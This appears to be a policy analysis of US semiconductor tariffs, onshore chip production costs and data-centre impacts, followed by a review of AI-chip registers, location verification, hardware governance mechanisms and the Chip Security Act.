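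China calls the American approach protectionism. In *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang objects that Washington is using access to its market as leverage over where companies build. His description is accurate, and it applies equally to Beijing's data-centre rule. Washington offers market access to foreign chipmakers that build in the United States, and Beijing denies it to Nvidia so that Huawei can grow. South Korea and Taiwan want to sell to the United States without giving up their lead at home. If these policies work, the world will have several partly separate chip industries, and counting AI chips will require cooperation from more than one government.

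## Do tariffs bring chip production home, and what do they cost?

The American plants that made advanced chips in 2026 all began as projects years before the United States put a tariff on AI chips. The threat of a wider tariff may have helped win some newer pledges, but none of the plants promised after that threat has produced anything yet. Published estimates of the cost of a broad tariff run to hundreds of billions of dollars. CCIA, a trade association that opposes the tariff, produced one of the best-known estimates and funded another. This account is current to late October 2026.

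### What is running and what is still a plan

TSMC has pledged $265 billion for its Arizona campus, where one plant now makes chips in volume. When the company planned that plant in 2020, it intended it to make 20,000 wafers a month. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the plant's first Blackwell wafer, but its dies still had to go to Asia for packaging.

TSMC has finished building the second plant, which will make 3-nanometre chips, and expects high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). In 2022 TSMC said the two plants together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month.

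TSMC's plans after that are much less definite. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its pledge, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the money would probably pay for four or more additional plants, including packaging plants. Analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but no "firm schedule", because the pace would depend on the market and on customers (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* estimates that a 2-nanometre plant costs $25 billion to $35 billion, so $100 billion would buy three or four.

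TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas. It has discussed using part of Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, but the two sides publicly disagree about who would run the plant. TSMC is developing 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, according to Observer. Plants differ in size, but most of the company's new capacity will probably still be in Taiwan.

American packaging is at an earlier stage. Amkor expects to finish its Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, and TSMC aims to offer CoWoS packaging in the state by 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Amkor says its site will eventually have about 750,000 square feet of cleanroom, but one can't tell from floor space how many AI chips it could package. Intel already uses a rival method for advanced packaging in New Mexico. Wei told analysts that he would welcome a newer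 version of that method, because TSMC's own packaging lines were so full that the shortage "limits my customers' growth".

No plant in the United States makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. SK Hynix is building one in Indiana and plans to start production there in 2028, using memory dies from South Korea. A photograph published with Ma's article shows that the plant was still a construction site on 28 August 2026. Micron is building a memory plant in Idaho and announced in June 2025 that it would also package HBM in the United States. Even if every company keeps to its dates, no AI chip could go through all the main production steps in the United States before 2028.

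### Which came first, the money or the tariff?

The table sets the main commitments beside the subsidies and chip tariffs that companies knew about at the time.

| Commitment | Date | Public money | Tariffs on Taiwanese or South Korean chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona plant | May 2020 | Promises of federal and state support | None |
| TSMC's second plant | December 2022 | CHIPS Act passed that August, with grants and a 25 percent tax credit | None |
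| Amkor's Arizona packaging plant | November 2023 | Application for a CHIPS grant; $407 million awarded in 2024 | None |
| TSMC's third plant | April 2024 | $6.6 billion grant announced the same day | None |
| SK Hynix's Indiana plant | April 2024 | Application for a CHIPS grant; $458 million awarded that December | None |
| TSMC's extra $100 billion, including two packaging plants | March 2025 | 25 percent tax credit | Threatened since January 2025 |
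| TSMC's further $100 billion | July 2026 | 35 percent tax credit | Narrow tariff in force, phase two pending |

The companies made the first five commitments before President Trump began threatening a chip tariff in January 2025, so the threat cannot explain them. Subsidies explain these projects better. The tax credit is probably worth more to TSMC than its grant. A 35 percent credit on a $30 billion plant would return $10.5 billion if all the spending qualified, while the $6.6 billion grant covers three plants.

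The credit also makes it harder to attribute the latest pledge to tariffs. Companies qualify only if they begin construction by the end of 2026, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), a study by a technology-policy think tank. A chipmaker that expected to need another American plant therefore had a good reason to commit in 2026 even without the threat of tariffs.

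TSMC's March 2025 pledge is the one most likely to have been influenced by tariffs. Five weeks earlier, Trump had said that chipmakers needed an incentive, not more money, and proposed a tax of 25, 50 or even 100 percent. TSMC itself credits its customers. In January 2026 it brought production at its second plant forward from 2028 because American clients had urged it to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. When reporters asked whether further commitments were linked to tariff cuts, Wei did not answer directly. In July he credited leading American customers and support from federal, state and city governments.

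These statements are weak evidence, because a company seeking tariff relief is unlikely to admit that it acted under threat. TSMC's behaviour elsewhere is better evidence. It opened a plant in Japan at the end of 2024 and is building another in Germany, both with large subsidies, although neither Japan nor the European Union had threatened to tax its chips. It now plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028. Subsidies and nearby customers can evidently bring TSMC abroad without a tariff. The United States has attracted far more investment than Japan or the European Union, which could be because of the tariff threat or because the biggest buyers of AI chips are American.

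### How much more does an American chip cost?

CSIS estimates that a factory for older logic chips costs 10 percent more to build in the United States than in Taiwan, and 35 percent more to operate, after existing subsidies. Labour costs two to four times as much in the United States as in Asia. For TSMC's Arizona plant, CSIS uses a higher figure from Morris Chang, who said producing a chip there costs 50 percent more. Chang founded TSMC but retired in 2018, and his figure comes from a remark rather than audited costs.

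TSMC's accounts offer a rough check. The company expects new overseas plants to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four points later. If overseas chips sell for the same price as Taiwanese ones, then:

extra cost = margin loss ÷ (overseas share of output × production cost as a share of revenue)

Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that plants outside Taiwan could have about 20 percent of TSMC's capacity by 2028. Production costs were about 32 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A loss of three to four points of gross margin would therefore mean that overseas production costs 47 to 63 percent more, which is close to Chang's figure. However, the overseas plants include those in Japan and Germany, and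 any plant is expensive while starting up.

The losses have been smaller than TSMC first predicted. It forecast a loss of two to three percentage points of gross margin for 2025 and later cut that to one to two (TSMC, 2025). *台积电法说会* (张) reports that the company expects to lose close to two points in 2026. TSMC can easily afford this because its total gross margin is above 65 percent.

### A break-even for one chip

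Suppose a $20,000 wafer yields 50 good dies, so a die made in Taiwan sells for $400. The finished AI chip sells for $30,000. If making the die in Arizona costs 50 percent more, how does the extra cost compare with a 25 percent duty?

The extra cost of an American die depends partly on how TSMC prices it. Production costs are about 32 percent of TSMC's revenue, so a $400 die costs about $128 to make, and a 50 percent increase in that cost adds $64. The buyer would therefore pay between $64 more, if TSMC passed on only the added cost, and $200 more, if it raised its price by 50 percent too.

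The duty also depends on the value that customs taxes. If customs uses the selling price of $30,000, the duty is $7,500. But it might use the price that Nvidia pays its contractors, which is much lower. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 75 percent, which suggests that a $30,000 chip costs Nvidia about $7,500. The duty on $7,500 would be $1,875.

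| What the company moves to the United States | Extra cost per chip | Duty saved if customs values the chip at $30,000 | Duty saved if customs values it at $7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die, and the whole chip becomes duty-free | $64–200 | $7,500 | $1,875 |
| The die, and only its own value becomes duty-free | $64–200 | $100 | $100 |
| Every step, if each costs 50 percent more | $3,750 | $7,500 | $1,875 |

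If using an American die exempts the whole chip from duty, even a 3 percent tariff would cover the extra cost of making the die in the United States, but if it exempts only the die's own value, a 25 percent tariff may not. Moving every production step to the United States would save money at the higher customs value but not at the lower one. The last row is the least certain because nobody has published reliable American costs for HBM or for packaging AI chips at scale.

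The design of the tariff relief therefore matters more than the tariff rate. A government that wants wafer plants could get them with a low tariff and a generous origin rule, but that rule would not help bring packaging or memory production home.

### Building takes longer than paying

Price does not seem to limit American production today. Customers asked TSMC to open the second Arizona plant sooner, despite the higher costs, and the first is already profitable. In October Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. TSMC can therefore sell whatever it makes in Arizona without help from a tariff.

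New chip plants take years to reach production. TSMC announced its second Arizona plant in December 2022 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. Hartware reports that TSMC took up to three years to build its first Arizona plant but has since cut the time to build a plant abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Construction is only part of the wait, however. CSIS estimates that an American plant takes more than three years from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than one in Taiwan.

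One reason is a shortage of labour. In July, TSMC's chief financial officer cited "physical constraints", including too few construction workers and limited infrastructure, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma. CSIS expects the American chip industry to need nearly 115,000 more employees by 2030 and estimates that about 67,000 of those jobs could stay vacant. A tariff does not by itself add trained engineers, and if it led several companies to build at once, they would compete for the same ones.

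Suppose a 25% tariff took effect in January 2027 and a chipmaker decided that month to build a plant, which might start production in 2030. Until then, a cloud company that imported 100,000 AI chips a year at $30,000 each would pay $750 million a year in duty, or $2.25 billion over three years, unless an exemption or quota covered the chips.

More American wafer plants would not lead to more AI chips without more packaging and memory, which are scarcer than dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would make 12 million dies a year, a large number compared with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. TSMC's first Arizona plant will make far fewer than 12 million AI dies a year because it has other customers, including Apple.

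A tariff could do more to influence where companies put the plants they would build anyway. If the threat of a tariff led TSMC to build two of its 13 planned Taiwanese plants in the United States instead, that would be a success for the policy, though it would not increase the world's supply of chips.

### What would a broad tariff cost data centres?

Both main estimates start from a McKinsey projection that companies will spend $2.7 trillion on data centres by 2030. CSIS, whose brief CCIA funded, calculates that 54 cents of each dollar goes to chips, or about $1.44 trillion in total. A 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would then add the same amount to the cost.

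This estimate is too high because it applies the tariff to all the chips the United States uses, while CSIS itself says that only about 60 percent are imported. Taxing only the imported chips lowers the cost to about $864 billion at a 100 percent rate and $216 billion at 25 percent. Another CSIS scenario exempts Taiwan, which leaves 15.8 percent of data-centre chips subject to duty. CSIS puts the cost of that scenario at $379 billion at a 100 percent rate, but 15.8 percent of its $1.2 trillion figure for chips is only $190 billion.

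CSIS thinks the tariff would add "minimal cost" if the government exempted companies that commit to manufacture in the United States, because most of the large chip companies have made such commitments. This is the brief's most relevant scenario, since it is closer to what the administration has described than a 100 percent tariff on everything, but it gets the least attention. An earlier CSIS commentary, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, put the added cost of current and proposed tariffs at $75 billion to $100 billion over five years.

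CCIA models the loss of the data-centre exemption under a 25 percent tariff that also covers servers. It multiplies the share of data-centre spending that goes on computing equipment by the share of that equipment that comes from abroad, and by the tariff rate:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

Applying this to five-sixths of the $2.7 trillion, to leave out 2025, gives a tax of $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year. CCIA assumes that buyers pay all of it. According to The Next Web, the estimate depends most on the assumed 80 percent import share. That share is reasonably well supported, since it is the middle of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 percent. But the calculation leaves out the duty-free quotas promised to Taiwan, which could remove much of the tax.

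### Where the 243,000 jobs come from

CCIA's better-known figures, $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, depend on how many projects the tax would stop. CCIA splits the spending into three groups and assigns each a rate:

- 10 percent of spending by large cloud companies that pay for their own projects, which are 60 percent of the total;
- 40 percent of spending by developers that rely on debt, which are 30 percent of the total;
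- 20 percent of the remaining tenth.

Together these add up to 20 percent of planned spending, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA treats each lost dollar of investment as a lost dollar of GDP, which gives a loss of $90 billion a year, or 0.29 percent of the economy. It then converts this into 243,000 lost jobs using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links lost output to unemployment.

The three rates are assumptions. CCIA gives a plausible explanation of why indebted developers are more vulnerable than Microsoft or Google, but it does not derive the 40 percent from past cancellations. If each rate were half as high, the results would be $45 billion and about 122,000 jobs. The total also counts projects that companies postpone beyond 2030.

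CCIA probably also overstates the loss from projects that move abroad. It says each dollar of data-centre spending adds about 65 cents directly to the American economy, including the profit that firms like Nvidia make on imported chips. By its figures, about 62 cents of the dollar goes on imported equipment. That leaves 38 cents spent at home, so the other 27 of the 65 cents must be design profits. But Nvidia would still make that profit if a data centre moved from Ohio to Ireland, because it would still sell the chips.

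The chip shortage is another reason a tariff might reduce the number of American data centres by less than CCIA expects, while still making them more expensive. If one company cancels an order, another can buy the chips, and some of those buyers will be American. Nvidia could also absorb part of the duty out of its 75 percent margin, although it has little reason to do so while customers are queuing.

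However, CCIA's figure of $2.7 trillion in spending for 2025 to 2030 looks low. ITIF says that investment by the top five cloud companies in the United States is on track to reach $1 trillion by 2027. With more spending to tax, the cost in dollars would be higher than CCIA estimates.

### Estimates for the whole economy

ITIF, whose supporters include technology companies, models a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips. In its model, the tariff raises prices by 22.6 percent, and each 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by 1.15 percent. American companies therefore buy $12.5 billion less technology in the first year. That shrinks the country's stock of computing equipment by 3.2 percent, which lowers economic growth by 0.19 percent. By the tenth year, the cumulative loss is $1.6 trillion, or about $4,825 per person.

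These steps contain large errors in both directions. The model treats a 22.6 percent rise in chip prices as an equal rise in the price of everything that contains chips, which greatly exaggerates the effect on a laptop or a factory robot. But it starts from only $48.1 billion of chip imports, which cannot include servers, since Taiwan alone sent the United States $86 billion of those in 2025. It also leaves out any benefit from new American plants. The result suggests that the cost grows over time as companies invest less, but the exact figure is unreliable.

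A 50 percent tariff would cost over $122 billion in the first year, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026). In *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025), ITIF argued that the government would lose more in income and consumption taxes than it collected in duty, for a net loss of over $165 billion by the tenth year.

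The January 2026 tariff costs far less than any of this. *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, starts with $241 billion of imports and a cost of $31 billion a year, then subtracts exemptions and trade deals to reach $4 billion to $8 billion. Even that looks too high, because the study counts all chips and related parts, while the tariff covers only those within certain performance bands. The tariff mainly affects Nvidia's licensed sales to China, and a 25 percent duty on those sales in the two quarters to October would be less than $825 million.

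### What happened with steel and washing machines

Researchers with no stake in AI chips have studied the effects of earlier tariffs. The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, estimated in 2023 that the 2018 Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium had raised American output of the two metals by more than $2 billion in 2021 but lowered output that year in industries that use them by more than $3 billion. Two Federal Reserve economists, Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, found that manufacturers more exposed to the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 lost jobs relative to others, because higher input costs and foreign retaliation outweighed the benefit of protection from imports.

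Tariffs should have raised domestic production more easily for steel than for chips, because American mills had idle furnaces in 2018 and could raise output within months, whereas the United States has no idle AI chip plants. Steel imports have fallen again in 2026, when commodity-grade steel faces a 50 percent duty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That shows that tariffs reduce imports, but not whether American mills have made up the difference.

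Washing machines are a better example for supporters of tariffs. The United States taxed imported washers in 2018 under a different law, and Samsung and LG opened American factories. Flaaen and two co-authors estimated that the tariffs created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers roughly $815,000 a year per job. So tariffs can move factories, at least when the product is simple and a plant takes a year or two to build. The cost per job might matter less for chips, where the aim is a secure supply.

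### The best case for tariffs

Subsidies mostly reduce the cost of building a plant, but America's cost disadvantage is larger in operating one. If CSIS is right that operating costs are 35 percent higher, a subsidised plant could lose orders to Taiwan whenever chips became plentiful. Today's shortage hides this problem. A tariff would give buyers a reason to prefer the American plant for as long as the tariff lasted. In a slump, when TSMC had to choose which plants to idle, that might keep its Arizona plants running.

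This argument is sound unless building one American plant fully exempts a company's imports from the tariff. A tariff also doesn't help American-made chips compete abroad with cheaper Taiwanese ones.

Duties on tools and materials make it harder to bring chip production home. Metal tariffs have already raised the cost of building American plants, and ABI Research's *Semiconductor Exemptions Limit "Pain" but Supply Chain Will Still Be Hit* warns that the higher cost of imported materials threatens projects like TSMC's and Intel's. Phase two could extend to chipmaking equipment, according to The Next Web. Some of that equipment, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, has no American substitute.

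Suppose a $30 billion plant spends $20 billion on tools and imports half of them. A 25 percent duty on those imports would cost $2.5 billion, almost a quarter of the plant's maximum tax credit. Spread over five years of production at 20,000 wafers a month, the duty would add about $2,100 per wafer, or $42 per die, raising the extra cost of an American die from $64–200 to $106–242. The government can avoid this by exempting tools for American plants, and without that exemption, a tariff meant to bring production home makes little sense.

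A production subsidy could also create lasting demand, at no direct cost to buyers. A subsidy of $200 per American-made die would close the gap in the example above, and would cost $1 billion a year for 5 million dies. A 25 percent duty on 5 million imported chips at $30,000 each would cost buyers $37.5 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the subsidy's advantage, because the government can spend the revenue from the duty, while Congress would have to fund the subsidy every year. Congress could cancel the subsidy as easily as a president could cancel a tariff.

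As a compromise, CSIS proposes exempting chips for American data centres for five years, then phasing in the tariff as domestic capacity, measured in wafers a month, passes set milestones. Buyers would not pay the tariff before chipmakers had time to build American plants, and chipmakers would know that protection was coming. But they might reasonably decline to invest $30 billion in anticipation of a tariff due in 2031, under a different president.

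## What do monitoring and verification schemes need from chip production?

Researchers who want to govern AI through its chips have asked chipmakers to help count chips as they leave the factory, check where each chip is, record or limit what it computes, and fit it with checking devices that rival governments trust. A full count needs foundries and packaging companies to cooperate. A location check mostly needs the chip's designer, and a mutually trusted device may need its own closely watched supply chain. As of 4 December 2026, the US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported AI chips.

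### Counting chips and keeping a register

A production register would list every AI chip by serial number and record each change of owner. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. If monitors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also allows a cap on annual production, so that no country has enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

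Counting chips would naturally start at foundries, but the number of wafers isn't enough, because the share of working dies varies. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. It would have 420,000 working dies if 70 percent work and 480,000 if 80 percent do, so an inspector who knew only the number of wafers could miss 60,000 chips. A chip register would therefore need the test results for each wafer and a record of what happened to the rejected dies.

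Packaging companies can provide a second count, because they receive dies and memory and ship finished chips. If each chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a packaging plant that received 80,000 stacks should be able to account for about 10,000 chips, minus breakages. Packaging is also the first step that produces a complete chip to register.

A serial number on a label is easy to copy. Advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, and a chip that is switched on can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest using serial numbers for a first check and the key for confirmation. They cite a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers.

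*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that foundries and chipmakers report their volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records. The United States already requires foundries to file quarterly reports on certain chip-designer customers, but those reports are meant to identify the customers.

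The register would become less accurate after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but it sells others through server builders, or through distributors who supply small resellers around the world. American export records show how many chips a company shipped and to whom, but not who has them today. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give each owner a day or two to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

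They expect such requests to add little to data centres' existing work, since about 0.45 percent of chips fail and need replacing each year. This holds for checks across the whole market. If smugglers had diverted 1 percent of a million exported chips, 300 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one missing chip, and data centres would replace about 4,500 chips that year anyway. Checking a single suspect would add much more work. For the same chance of catching an owner who had resold 40 of its 2,000 chips, officials would have to recall about 145, sixteen times as many as the owner would normally replace in a year.

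Governments can register chips already sold, because these chips have serial numbers too, but would depend on owners to declare them. Nobody has an exact count of past production to check the declarations against.

### Checking where a chip is

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

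maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But a slow reply proves little, since network congestion also causes delays. The method also can't always show which side of a border a chip is on. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from Nanning, China, about 320 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining replies to several servers.

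Firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip, is the production step that matters most here. The designer has to write and sign the update, because the chip rejects unsigned code, but the foundry does not have to do anything new. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, so the method can work on some chips that have been sold. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business earned $89 billion in a single quarter this year, so the cost is not a serious obstacle.

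A location check works only once a chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect a theft from a lorry or warehouse when it happens. Officials would notice only later, when an expected chip failed to report, and they would need a register to know which chips to expect. An owner might also disguise the route a message takes, or an attacker might take over a landmark. Putting many landmarks near high-risk countries makes deception harder but does not rule it out.

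### Recording or limiting what a chip does

Researchers have proposed learning what a chip is computing through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to the chip that report on or limit its use.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an influential early plan in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check a sample against the developer's account of its work. In 2024 three publications developed the idea of governable chips. An overview by Sastry and colleagues made the general case for compute governance and discussed governable chips alongside other policies. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed building on the security functions that AI chips already had. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined two designs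 for exported chips. One would stop working unless someone renewed its licence, and the other could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of chips.

Of these proposals, location checks have come closest to general use. Some of the security functions that CNAS had in mind are also common now. Secure boot restricts a chip to firmware that its maker has signed. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip attest to its configuration by signing a statement that others can check.

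A government enforcing a rule on AI training would need more than that, because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips. Suppose an agreement required approval for any run above 10^25 operations. If 10,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, the total would be:

10,000 × 989.5 trillion × 40% × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

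If a run is three times the limit but each chip has done only a ten-thousandth of it, no single chip's records can reveal the violation, so the chips have to exchange signed records and add them up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of April 2025, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work for jobs that used several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them.

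Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four places to add such features:

| Change | Production step | Whose help it takes | Possible on chips already sold? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the processors that manage the AI chips | None | The data centre's operator | Yes | Easy to replace, unless secure hardware vouches for it |
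| New firmware | Firmware | The designer of the chip or component | Yes, if the hardware is secure enough | Outsiders struggle to audit it |
| Added or replaced components | Server assembly, or later in the data centre | Component makers and the operator | Yes | Easier to disconnect |
| New circuits in the chip or on its board | Design, then fabrication or board assembly | The designer and its manufacturers | No | Takes years |

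New circuits would give the best security but would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If designers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in the world's stock of chips would lengthen the wait, because older chips would stay useful for longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, and the new circuits will miss that date.

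Firmware could also make a chip stop unless a regulator or the manufacturer periodically authorises it. A smuggled chip would then fail when its authorisation expired. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports this idea as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, in addition to export controls, but does not claim that it would be perfectly secure. That limited aim is realistic, since a smuggler has the chip in hand and can spend months attacking its protections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments could also sell chips with limits on networking to countries that they would not trust with normal ones.

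Even perfect records would not show why someone ran a program. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching software for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Devices that rival states both trust

China has little reason to trust a report signed by an American chip running American firmware, and the United States would have as little reason to trust one signed by a Huawei chip. An agreement between them would need verification hardware that neither side could secretly control.

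Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model or the exact amount of compute used. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the AI chip. The device's owner could control the rules it enforces, or changing those rules could require signatures from several governments.

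Both sides could read the design because it would be open source, but they would also need to know that the device in the rack matches it. To make this possible, Petrie and colleagues suggest separating the factories that make the key parts from other production and putting them under extensive oversight. Inspectors would take samples and dismantle them to compare the circuits with the plans. The scheme therefore requires access to the guarantee processor's fabrication and packaging and to the assembly of the enclosure, and the two governments would have to agree on who does the inspecting.

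Some versions could be added to existing servers, for example by replacing the network interface controller, which connects a server to others, with one that contains the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think that outside developers might be able to do this without the AI chip designer's help. They guess that data-centre owners would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent ($3,000 to $6,000 on a $300,000 server), or 5 percent ($15,000) if regulations required it.

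Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider devices outside the chip. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. Inspectors can also use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing took place. If 10,000 H100s drew their full 7 megawatts all month but the declared jobs needed only half of that, the operator would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job on a small set of computers that both sides had secured.

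These outside devices are the most promising option for the millions of AI chips already in use, because simpler versions would not require changes to the chips. Power meters and network taps also do not need TSMC's newest process, so a country could probably have them made without TSMC or Nvidia. But Baker and colleagues expect that both built-in features and outside devices can be evaded until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

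Monitors would still need to count new chips, because a country with its own foundries could leave a flexHEG agreement by making chips without the device. They would have to watch those foundries to detect this.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. Later versions are more flexible. A draft posted by the House Rules Committee also accepts periodic inspections at the buyer's site, or an American company's certification that all its chips are accounted for and under its secure control. Under that draft, some exporters could comply without changing a chip or its firmware. Huizenga's mid-2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, first orders officials to assess the possible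 mechanisms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. According to the committee, the bill's sponsors argued that it would carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. In November the administration was discussing the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

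Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence authorisation bill with few changes. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. But nobody had published the final text, and Eastland's description, "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", doesn't specify how much chipmakers will have to build.

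The act might also create a partial register of chips. PolicyRisk, a site that analyses bills, says in its summary of the House version that Commerce could keep a record of each covered chip's location and user. That would cover exported chips but not the much larger number in American data centres. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a banned user.

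CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the act's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that don't need a licence to handle AI chips but would have to answer requests for information. It excludes the security mechanisms required for a licence, because under budget law a condition of a licence doesn't count as a mandate.

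The same defence package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over later changes. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate the rental of chips over the internet, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). The AI Overwatch Act now includes its own provisions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

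### What Nvidia has refused and offered

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected any feature that would let someone disable its chips remotely, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It has also ruled out secret tracking devices. Later in 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that checks a chip's location with the customer's knowledge, which is consistent with both positions. The software estimates location from communication delays and data reported by the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

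In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. But Nvidia already had working software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe than the association's.

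On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive faced senators' questions about export compliance, Nvidia went further and announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all of those were Blackwells, they would provide only about 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May. The announcement does not extend the requirement to other foreign buyers, such as banks or the large cloud companies. Nvidia has made considerable progress on tracking chips' location, but the announcement includes no feature that limits what a chip can do.

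### Security, privacy and lost sales

Critics of the act worry most about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

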